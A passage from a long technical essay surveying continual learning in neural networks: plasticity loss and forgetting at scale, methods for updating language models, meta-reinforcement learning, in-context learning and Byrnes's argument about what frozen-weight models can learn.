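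Another reply is that the experiments change tasks too abruptly. Lyle and colleagues had a network memorise random labels for a set of pictures, then replaced some of the labels at regular intervals. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm, while replacing 10% at a time caused a rapid decline, even though the total number of replacements was the same. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task into the next. A picture labelled "3" would slowly become equally likely to be labelled as any digit, and then slowly come to be labelled "8". A layer-normalised network fell from perfect accuracy to random guessing within 50 tasks when the changes were sudden, but stayed nearly perfect when they were spread over 50 small steps.

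This weakens the case that a slowly changing job would make a network lose its ability to learn. It applies less to a robot moved to a new building, or to a port office that replaces its whole rulebook overnight. Liu and Mou suggest artificially blending old and new data in such cases, but this slows adaptation when the system most needs to adapt quickly.

### Whether scale has solved both problems

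In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen argues that the field concentrated on the wrong problems because it spent years studying small networks. Developers train a large language model on general text, then on more specialised text, then on example answers, and then by reinforcement learning. This procedure would not work if each stage badly damaged what the model had already learned or left it unable to learn more. Lampinen attributes its success mostly to scale and pretraining, and partly to standard techniques such as normalisation and weight decay.

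The success of these pipelines rules out the worst fears about continued training. But a pipeline has only a few stages, and engineers choose their order, mix in old data and can repeat a stage that goes wrong. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. A system that updated its weights after every working day would go through about 250 stages in a year.

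Several of the experiments that Lampinen draws on support the claim about forgetting. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that wider networks, which have more units per layer, forgot less. One reason is that the weight changes that help different tasks are closer to perpendicular in wider networks, so they interfere less. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained models resist forgetting much better than models trained from scratch, and that this resistance increases with the size of both the model and the pretraining dataset.

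*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which Lampinen co-wrote, proposes a mechanism. Huang and colleagues mixed rare new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. They used simplified networks to see why. A narrow network learned a little of a rare task each time the task appeared, but lost it while training on common tasks before the next appearance. A wide network had more than enough capacity for the common tasks, so training on them soon stopped changing its weights much, and what it learned of the rare task could accumulate.

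These rare tasks kept coming back, however. A deployed system may need to remember a customs rule that it met once.

Other results conflict on whether scale reduces forgetting at all. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found in an experiment on image networks that width made almost no difference to forgetting. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that wide networks forget more when researchers train them to high accuracy. In *RL's Razor* (2025), language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all lost the same amount of old ability for a given gain on science questions. The survey by Hou and colleagues cites work in which forgetting got worse between 1 and 7 billion weights, but also evidence that some apparent forgetting is a recoverable loss of task alignment, with the underlying knowledge still there.

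Spare capacity, meaning a model's size relative to everything it has to store, could explain much of the conflict. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on English and Spanish text, using either 20 or 17,000 tokens per weight. They then trained both versions on more Spanish, with a penalty to protect the English. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one had little capacity left, so improving its Spanish made its English worse. Among models that predicted text equally well before the additional training, larger ones forgot less, but replay mattered more than size.

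*A Deafening Silence* (2026) makes a similar point about Pythia, a family of open language models. Forgetting fell from 3.1 nats in a model with 160 million weights to 0.1 nats in one with 12 billion. (A rise of 3.1 nats cuts the probability the model gives to the correct next token about 22-fold, and a rise of 0.1 cuts it by about a tenth.) But the larger models had been trained on less new text for their size, and they forgot more when trained on more. The paper describes forgetting at scale as "deferred rather than absent". A change to the optimiser cut forgetting by 39% to 68% across seven models without adding computation.

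*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) is the most direct test of Lampinen's claim as it applies to plasticity. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the sequence, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. The models used both layer normalisation and weight decay.

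Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The smallest two began to decline right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights held out until the seventh. The researchers fitted a curve to the point of onset:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

*P* is the number of weights outside the model's token tables, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token tasks the model can train on before it starts to decline. Doubling *P* raises *T* by only about 77%. A model with a billion such weights would start to decline after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens (1,800 per weight). According to Marek and colleagues, developers have trained some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so if the curve holds, some models pass that point before anyone uses them.

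That is an extrapolation from models no larger than 314 million weights, and the curve fits some of them poorly. The decline is also only a small percentage change in learning speed, far milder than the simulated ant's collapse. Three small models still lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages so that the data never shifted. The largest of the three took 475 billion tokens to become worse than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

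Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found something similar for early training. A first phase of training on random labels permanently lowered the later accuracy of small image networks but hardly affected large ones. Yet language models with up to a billion weights ended up worse at English if they spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. Part of that gap may come from less practice, since the comparison models had English in both halves, although Harwani and Zheng judged that half the training was largely enough.

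Lampinen is right that scale and pretraining have reduced both problems, and does not claim in the post that they are gone. The later evidence suggests that scale delays them. How long a delay a system needs depends on how much it has to learn and how often its developer starts again with a new model.

Lampinen thinks language models are still weak at cumulative learning. A person who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts learns the next one faster, and may also come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, but they still don't learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as that experience would suggest. The Vietnamese tests incidentally measured this. Before their decline set in, the models did get faster at learning Vietnamese as they trained on other languages. The improvement grew with scale, from about 0.5% in a model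 with 53 million weights to a little over 1.5% in the largest, after hundreds of billions of tokens of extra training. It would probably be greater for a related language, since the researchers picked Vietnamese because it has little in common with the other eight.

### Methods for updating language models

A method for updating a deployed model might store a new fact, add a skill without damaging the old ones, or make the next skill easier to learn. Only the last is cumulative learning, and very few experiments test for it.

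*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a model with a memory layer, a large table of trainable slots from which each token reads only a few. Training on new text would normally change every slot its tokens read, including slots that hold unrelated knowledge. The method changes only the slots that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does. It ranks slots with TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. In its usual form, the score is a slot's share of the reads in the new batch, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the total number of background batches divided by the number in which the slot appears. Suppose one slot gets 2% of the reads but appears in 900 of 1,000 background batches, while another gets 1% and appears in 9. The first scores about 0.002 and the second about 0.047, so training changes only the second.

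After training on new facts, the model's score on a test of older general knowledge fell by 89% with full finetuning, which changes all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA. With sparse memory finetuning it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

Follow-up work in 2026 confirms that sparse memory finetuning causes little forgetting, but it does not always find that the method learns as much as the alternatives. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical exam questions. Full finetuning reached 39.8% accuracy but lost 9.3 points on a trivia test and raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, by 44%. LoRA reached 39.0%, lost 6 points and raised perplexity by 17%. One sparse version reached 36.9%, lost about 1 point and raised perplexity by about 2%. Another sparse version,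 which replaced parts of the model instead of adding to it, ended with higher perplexity than LoRA. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also added memory layers to existing models and found little forgetting, while full finetuning learned little and badly damaged arithmetic reasoning.

The results for LoRA conflict too. It forgot less than full finetuning in the medical experiment, but Marek and colleagues found that it learned less and forgot more. Changing fewer weights evidently doesn't guarantee protection against forgetting, and which weights are changed matters more. All the sparse-memory tests measure how well a model learns facts or exam answers and retains what it already knew. None shows that one round of updates speeds up the next.

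*RL's Razor* looks at how far training moves a model's behaviour. It concludes that forgetting depends on the size of the shift in the model's outputs on the new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to produce smaller shifts than supervised finetuning, which trains on example answers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method X 20% of the time and by method Y 10% of the time, both correctly, and gets it wrong otherwise. Finetuning on examples that all use Y pushes the model towards using Y every time. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer the model happens to produce, so it might end up using X two thirds of the time and Y one third. Both models are now always right. A standard measure of the shift is the KL divergence

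Σ *p*_new × log(*p*_new / *p*_old)

which comes to 2.3 nats for the first model and 1.2 for the second.

The advantage is limited because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes. If a model would never guess which form the port office requires, the model won't learn it from rewards for right answers.

Self-distillation is meant to teach a model new information while keeping this shift small. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use one model in two roles. The "teacher" has an expert's demonstration in its context and the "student" does not. The student generates an answer, and training moves its predictions at each token towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, its behaviour shifts less than if it copied the expert's text. The method caused less forgetting than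 supervised finetuning, and a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can accumulate lasting skills in its weights, although the skills were few and were not shown to build on each other.

SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), has a model write its own training material. The model receives a passage and writes out what follows from it, and a brief finetuning run trains it on those notes. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards notes that improve the model's later answers. On questions about passages that were no longer in the context, accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL. The outer loop is a form of meta-learning, since it makes the model better at teaching itself. In this test, though,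 the model was still storing facts from passages, and it lost earlier ones as updates accumulated.

Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) removes the finetuning run. It trains a second network to read a document and produce, in a single pass, a LoRA adapter that lets the main model answer questions without the document in its context. On a test that hides one piece of information in a long text, accuracy was nearly perfect even when the text was more than four times as long as the main model's context window. The method inserts facts very quickly, but a firm with thousands of documents would still need some way to choose or combine the adapters.

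Changes to the weights don't have to last, either. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues have a model keep training on its input as it reads, so that some of its weights store what came earlier in the text. Meta-learning beforehand gives the model starting weights suited to this training. Models of this kind with 3 billion weights gained as much from longer inputs as models with full attention, which compare each token with all the earlier ones. They also ran 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention models on 128,000 tokens. But the updates are used only for the current input, so by the definition of continual learning as lasting change, this method is closer to a bigger context than to six months of experience at the shipping firm.

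Lampinen suspects that the sharp divide between a model's context and its weights may be the obstacle, since animals learn at every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, applies that idea to a network whose memory blocks update at different rates, some after a short stretch of text and others much less often. Their model, Hope, predicted text better than standard models of similar size, at sizes up to 1.3 billion weights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a month spent on one project would help the model learn the next one faster.

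## Experiments in which the ability to learn emerges from training

A person wrote the update rule for each of the weight-updating methods above. A network can also acquire a way of learning that isn't in its code. Its weights stay fixed while it learns this way, and the learning takes place in its activations, the numbers its units compute from the current input and any memory the network has.

### How a fixed network comes to learn

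Suppose a network plays two slot machines. One pays out on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, and the software randomly sets which is which at the start of each game of 100 pulls. After every pull, the network receives its choice and the result as input. It also has a memory, which the software clears between games.

A network that always pulls the left machine gets 50 payouts per game on average. One that stays with a machine after a payout and switches after a miss gets about 82, and one that keeps a running count of the evidence gets about 89. Reinforcement learning moves the weights towards whatever earns more over the whole game, so it favours weights that make the activations keep count, without anyone having to program the counting. If the researchers then freeze the weights, the count still changes with every pull, and the network can identify the better machine in a game it has never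 played.

This works only because the better machine varies. If it were always the left one, training would produce a network that pulls left regardless of the results.

This process is usually called meta-reinforcement learning. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as slow learning, in which training adjusts the weights over many tasks, and fast learning, in which the activations adapt to the current task.

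### The first demonstrations

Two groups published the idea in the same month. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next, on 20,000 games. Each game consisted of 100 pulls on a pair of slot machines with random payout rates. They then froze the network's weights. In new games, the best of their networks beat two standard algorithms designed for this problem, but not the Gittins index, which is optimal for it. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, it did no better than chance.

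In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) let the network's memory carry over between several attempts at one task, and reset it only when the task changed. They trained the network to maximize its total reward over all the attempts. In a maze with a hidden target, for instance, the best plan is to search efficiently on the first attempt and go straight to the target on the second.

Their network did best over short periods. With 50 slot machines and 10 pulls, it averaged 6.8 payouts, against 6.5 for an approximate Gittins index. With 500 pulls, it averaged 439, against 464 for the index. The network had the capacity to do better, because a copy that the researchers trained to imitate the index performed as well as the index did. Reinforcement learning had failed to find a learning procedure that the network was able to carry out.

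*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) suggests that the activations in such networks act as beliefs about which task the agent faces. On this view, the agent resembles the fixed rule that worked out which of ten known layouts was running in Abel and colleagues' grid world. It would learn quickly because training has already narrowed down what there is to learn.

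OpenAI's robot hand is a physical example. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network entirely in simulation. Their software widened the range of simulated conditions, such as the cube's size and the strength of gravity, as the network improved. An ordinary solver program chose the moves, so the network only had to carry them out with the fingers. In ten tests on the real hand, using a cube with built-in sensors, the network completed a full scramble of 26 face rotations twice and at least half of the sequence six times.

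Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the network was learning during use by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the researchers wiped the network's memory partway through, flips became slower and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually became rarer, although performance never fully recovered. They also trained a second, small network to predict from the first network's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start, but after the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds, more than 80% were correct.

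This is good evidence that learning took place in the activations. But the hand was learning the properties of one cube and one set of joints, and using them to adjust a skill it already had.

### AdA and XLand

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these experiments, which gave an agent much more to discover. It used the second version of XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own games, which DeepMind had introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The new version added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The software can hide some or all of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

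The agent, AdA, sees the world through a first-person camera and earns reward only while it satisfies the goal. Each try lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The scene then resets, but AdA keeps its memory. During training, it had between one and six tries at a task before the software cleared its memory and gave it a new task.

In one test task, some pairs of objects disappear when they touch, which leaves the agent at a dead end. AdA tested different combinations in its early attempts. Once it had found the right pair, it collected the objects more efficiently in later attempts. With eight attempts, its score on the last one was close to that of a copy whose weights the researchers had trained further on the test tasks.

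AdA's score rose with more tries on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to people. AdA improved about as quickly as the human players, or faster. Its absolute scores are harder to compare with the players' because they reported lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such tool use is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had hardly ever practised it.

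The choice of training tasks mattered a great deal, because most random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn anything from. One method selected tasks by comparing AdA's performance with that of an agent that did nothing. Another kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible performance. Agents trained with either method adapted much better than agents trained on tasks sampled uniformly at random.

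The type of memory also mattered. A plain recurrent network couldn't adapt in this world, but a transformer could because its attention mechanism gives it access to individual earlier moments. Adding attention to the recurrent network removed most of the difference.

Larger transformers did better, especially when they had more tries, and so did agents that trained on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. But a transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. It overtook the smaller one only when it spent the first 4 billion steps partly imitating an agent that the researchers had already trained.

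AdA learned its procedure for testing combinations of objects during training, without anyone writing it. Its ability to adapt was not a surprise, though, because the researchers had designed the repeated tries, the memory and the choice of tasks to produce an agent that adapts.

### In-context learning in transformers

In-context learning in language models is a better example of unplanned emergence. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigates which features of the training data produce this ability.

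The experiment used handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training example showed a transformer eight characters with numerical labels, followed by one more character to label. A character's label never changed during training, so the transformer could have memorised every label. The test used new characters, randomly labelled 0 or 1, so the transformer could score above 50% only by looking back at the labelled examples.

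For in-context learning to appear, the data had to be "bursty", meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one example, as a name does in a news story. There also had to be many different characters, each of them rare. In-context learning was stronger when a character had several possible labels or appeared in more varied handwriting, since both make memorising harder.

Networks trained this way usually either learned from context or memorised the characters, but not both. They did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as is roughly true of words in natural language. They memorised the common characters and relied on context for the rare ones.

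Transformers learned in context from this data, but recurrent networks of the same size did not. This doesn't contradict the slot-machine experiments, where memorising the right answer was useless because it changed with every game. Here the labels were fixed, so a network could memorise them instead of learning in context.

The ability can also fade with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for up to 100 times as long. In-context learning appeared and then gradually disappeared as the networks came to rely on memorised labels, even though their training error was still falling. Making the networks deeper did not prevent this. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it.

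*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports another remedy. When the character to be labelled was an exact copy of one in the context, the competing strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted. So in-context learning need not fade, but an ability that emerges from training can also be lost through training that stops favouring it. Language models are trained on far more names and topics than these networks were on characters, which probably helps to protect their in-context learning.

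#### What the layers compute

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes a mechanism for simple problems. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), and the task is to find *w* such that *y* = *wx*. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size *η*, gives

*w* = *η* Σᵢ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢ

and the prediction for a new input *x* is then

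*η* Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ *x*)

A simplified attention layer computes the same sum by multiplying the new input by each earlier one and using the products to weight the earlier answers. If the context holds the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and *η* is 0.1, the first layer's implied *w* is 1. A second step raises it to 1.5 and a third to 1.75, approaching the true value of 2. These values of *w* exist only in the transformer's activations, not in its weights.

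When the researchers trained transformers made only of attention layers on such problems, they found strong evidence that training produces this solution, or an accelerated form of it in deeper networks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that transformers use a second-order method, which takes into account the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the example above, Newton's method, a standard second-order algorithm, would reach *w* = 2 in one step.

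In both accounts, a learning algorithm emerges from training. But fitting a line is a very small learning problem, and neither result shows that a large language model does the same thing when it reads an unfamiliar manual.

### Imitating a learner

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to copy a learning algorithm into a transformer. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and recorded everything each agent did, from its first attempts to its last. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the preceding history. Because the recorded agents improved over time, the transformer had to predict actions that were slightly better than those in its context.

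In one task, the transformer had to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 81 squares. In another, it had to find a hidden key and a hidden door, which could be placed in 6,561 combinations of locations. It had seen fewer than 2,000 of these in training. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved from attempt to attempt and reached nearly the best possible score. It also needed less experience than the algorithms it had imitated. A transformer trained only on recordings of experts mostly failed to improve, presumably because experts don't show how to learn an unfamiliar task.

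The LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's in-context RL paper* argues that it is wrong to interpret these results as in-context reinforcement learning. One alternative it offers is that the transformer just copies an earlier successful run. The tasks make this objection plausible. In the dark room, the agent only has to learn the position of one square, so it could follow a search routine learned in training and then keep returning to where it found the reward.

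Two of the paper's tests suggest that the transformer did more than copy. When Laskin and colleagues filled the context with the actions of a half-trained agent, the transformer improved on them until it was nearly perfect, while the expert imitator stayed at about the level it had been shown. In a game with ten slot machines, the odd-numbered machines were usually better during training and the even-numbered ones during testing, yet the transformer still did almost as well as the algorithm it was trained to imitate. It had evidently learned a procedure that works outside its training tasks, though the problems tested were very simple.

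Algorithm distillation has been less successful on a larger scale. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) report in *Vintix II* that versions covering several domains had limited success on unseen tasks. They instead used the Decision Pre-Trained Transformer, which learns to predict good actions from a sample of experience. After training on hundreds of varied tasks, their agent did clearly better on tasks held back from training.

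Imitation also depends on the quality of the recordings. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) trains a transformer to estimate the value of each action, based on the reward that followed and the estimated value of the next situation. This worked better than imitation when the recorded agents had acted badly or at random, but the transformer could still overestimate the value of actions that the recordings didn't cover.

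### Training language models across several attempts

Researchers have recently applied the approach of *RL²* to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model with 4 billion weights up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and the reflection went into its context for the next attempt. Training scored the actions in attempt *n* by

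*G*ₙ = *g*ₙ + *γ* *g*ₙ₊₁ + *γ*² *g*ₙ₊₂ + …

where *g*ₙ is the reward from that attempt and *γ* sets how much later attempts count. With *γ* at 0.6, a failed first attempt that leads to success on the second earns 0.6 of the reward for succeeding at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give it nothing, however much it revealed.

The percentages below show how often each model had succeeded within one, two or three attempts. Webshop is a simulated online shop, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

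| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the new method did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect from a model that explores first. Both methods used the same number of attempts in training, but the new one took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another.

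Some of the gain could come from variety, since a model that tries three different things is more likely to succeed once even if it learns nothing from its failures. Jiang and colleagues did find that their model's attempts were more varied. But the contents of its memory also mattered. The model reached 69.5% in MineSweeper with only records of past attempts in its context, and 80.5% with only its reflections. Keeping both was worse than keeping only the reflections.

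The benefit carried over to two kinds of text-simulated household task that were absent from training. On tasks that involved cooling an object, the success rate was 81%, compared with 58% after ordinary training. *MAGE* (2026) uses a similar design for games against other agents. A model plays the same opponent several times, writes reflections between games, and is trained on its reward in the last game.

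### What training has to supply

These experiments use different networks and tasks, but in most of them the ability to learn emerges only if the tasks vary enough that no single memorised answer will do. In the robot hand project, researchers could read the size of a block from the network's memory with 68% accuracy after the least varied training and 83% after the most varied, though the more varied training also lasted longer.

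The network's memory has to cover enough earlier attempts for it to learn from them. Laskin and colleagues' transformer needed a context of two to four attempts to learn nearly as well as possible. Training also has to include enough attempts at each task. AdA, trained on at most six attempts per task, stopped improving after 13. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the memory to match, the agent kept adapting for more than 30 minutes. Lengthening the memory without adding attempts brought no benefit, because the agent had never learned to use the extra space. Researchers disagree about whether such learning has a limit that more training cannot raise.

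Finally, adapting has to improve performance on the training objective. In the reinforcement learning experiments it brings more reward, and in text prediction it reduces error. If memorising improves performance more, as it eventually did for Singh and colleagues' networks, the ability to adapt may fade.

Hardly any of this work tests for lasting change. Wang and colleagues cleared their network's memory after every game, and Bauer and colleagues cleared AdA's after every task, so neither agent carried anything over from one game or task to the next.

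A test of lasting change would let the agent keep its memory across many different tasks and measure whether it learned the later ones faster. Training an agent to do this by the same method would require much more simulated experience. AdA's longest stretch on one task in its main training was four minutes. An employee works a thousand hours in six months, which is 15,000 times as long, so the same amount of simulated experience would contain at most 1/15,000 as many complete stretches to learn from.

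Written reflections might require fewer resources. A model that has learned to write useful notes after failing at MineSweeper could save them in an external memory. Jiang and colleagues tested the model's notes only on further attempts at the same task, so it remains unknown whether they would help with a different task a month later.

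## The dispute over what a model with frozen weights can learn

A network can learn during use without changing its weights, but so far researchers have shown this mostly on small problems. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that such learning must fall far short of what a brain achieves by changing itself over years, or a reinforcement learning program over millions of steps. Readers disputed this at length in the comments.

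### Copying a learner

Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, a program that starts from random weights and learns to play Atari games. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the network estimates *Q*(*s*,*a*), the total reward it can expect from then on. In its simplest form, the learning rule after each move is

*Q*(*s*,*a*) ← *Q*(*s*,*a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′,*a*′) − *Q*(*s*,*a*)]

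where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, *γ* discounts later rewards, and *α* is the step size. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next action is worth 6, *γ* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.1, the estimate rises to 5.14. Each update relies on estimates that earlier updates produced. When a reward arrives 50 moves after the action that earned it, a chain of about 50 updates may have to pass the information back.

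Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of such a network while the network gets better at the game Breakout over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer and lets it play. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over the next 10 million moves until it played far better than anything it had seen, even if its context could hold all 10 million. His argument has roughly these steps:

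1. The Q-network improves because an update rule changes its weights millions of times, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. The transformer's weights are frozen, so it can reproduce that improvement only in its activations.
3. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps.
4. A transformer can't practically run a different large learning algorithm inside its activations for millions of steps, even if it writes out its reasoning.
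5. Therefore the frozen transformer won't go on improving as the Q-network would.

Byrnes applies this to people too. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying category theory. But he doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years on a field nobody has written about.

The third step is the most open to challenge. One reader pointed out that the transformer doesn't have to reproduce the Q-network's algorithm, because any procedure that kept improving would be enough. Another trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard slot-machine algorithm over 50 pulls, and found that it kept learning until the 100th pull. But playing slot machines only requires keeping a tally, which is easy to extend, while learning Breakout from nothing requires skills that depend on other skills.

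Byrnes proposed a harder test for such claims, in which the imitator trains only on the early part of a learner's history, well before the learner reaches its best, and must then beat everything in its training data. Laskin and colleagues' transformer improved on the half-trained play in its context, but that doesn't settle the question, because the transformer had trained on complete histories in which other agents went on to play well.

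### Ideal imitation

The argument doesn't apply to an ideal imitator. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. It gives shorter programs more starting weight, with a program of *ℓ* bits weighted in proportion to 2^−*ℓ*. The Q-network and its update rule together are one of these programs. With enough data, the method would predict the network's future moves, including how they improve, about as well as that program could. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds a theory of agents on this ideal, in which purposeful behaviour comes from inference instead of from maximising a reward.

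No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Training a transformer searches only the functions that a transformer of that design can compute, and finds one that fits the data closely. Byrnes adds that even ambitious published searches over learning algorithms have covered a space of only about 100 bits, far fewer than the code for one real algorithm takes up.

Byrnes's stated conclusion covers only imitation followed by freezing, and he warns readers not to infer that language models are stupid or can't lead to superintelligence. A system that repeatedly trained on its own output would fall outside the argument, because its weights would keep changing. In the comments, he conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between this claim and others he holds. He also believes that reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen model to learn continually, and that a model can't use a body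 of new concepts fluently unless nearly all of them are in its weights. The first argument doesn't establish these wider claims, which matter more for current systems because developers train them by reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes supports the claim about concepts with a thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then later puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at hard questions whose answers are not in the books.

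Linear algebra is the study of matrices (grids of numbers) and the operations they represent. Its concepts are defined in terms of one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means little to someone who doesn't know what multiplying by a matrix does. Byrnes says a student with the same books would make progress, but only over weeks or months in which her brain changed. Sending her finished notes back to her earlier self wouldn't help much, because the earlier self would still have to learn the subject. He thinks the notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed matrices in the nineteenth century, would help the model just as little.

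The technical reason is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A transformer computes each new token in a forward pass, which sends numbers up a fixed stack of layers. At each layer the model can draw on earlier tokens, but only on what lower layers computed about them. Nothing travels from a high layer back down to a low one within the pass.

Suppose, to pick arbitrary numbers, that a model has 80 layers and needs ten to work out a new concept from concepts it has already worked out. It can process many unrelated concepts in parallel, but a chain of eight, each depending on the one before, would use all 80 layers and leave none for answering the question. At the next token, the model starts again at the first layer with the same weights and the same unfamiliar textbook. Nobody knows how many layers a concept takes, but a long enough chain would exceed the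 capacity of any model with a fixed number of layers.

### Whether writing gets around the limit

The most persistent of Byrnes's critics replied that a language model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. The top layer's output determines the next token, which the bottom layer then reads. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore use up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. Byrnes accepts that, in a trivial sense, a model can compute anything this way, since it could follow the instructions of a simple computer without understanding the program. But he denies that it could come to understand a subject this way.

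A choice among 131,072 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits, while the activations in a single layer consist of thousands of numbers. The critic thought 17 bits per token might still be enough. After long reasoning, the model could write a good explanation of what a matrix does, using words it learned in training, and later passes could absorb that explanation in their first few layers. The software also stores the activations for earlier tokens so that later ones can use them. The critic thought these stored activations could work much as changed weights do, because both alter how the model processes later tokens.

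Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain explanations like that, and that the model's own notes would only add more of the same kind of material. He holds that no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model with no previous exposure to the subject.

A simple calculation shows why the dispute is hard to settle by argument. If every concept is defined by two earlier ones, spelling out the tenth in familiar terms takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, references. People avoid this by learning to treat each concept as a unit. A frozen model's stored activations would also need to represent each concept as a unit, at layers low enough for later passes to build on. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this and that training on text might never produce a mechanism for it.

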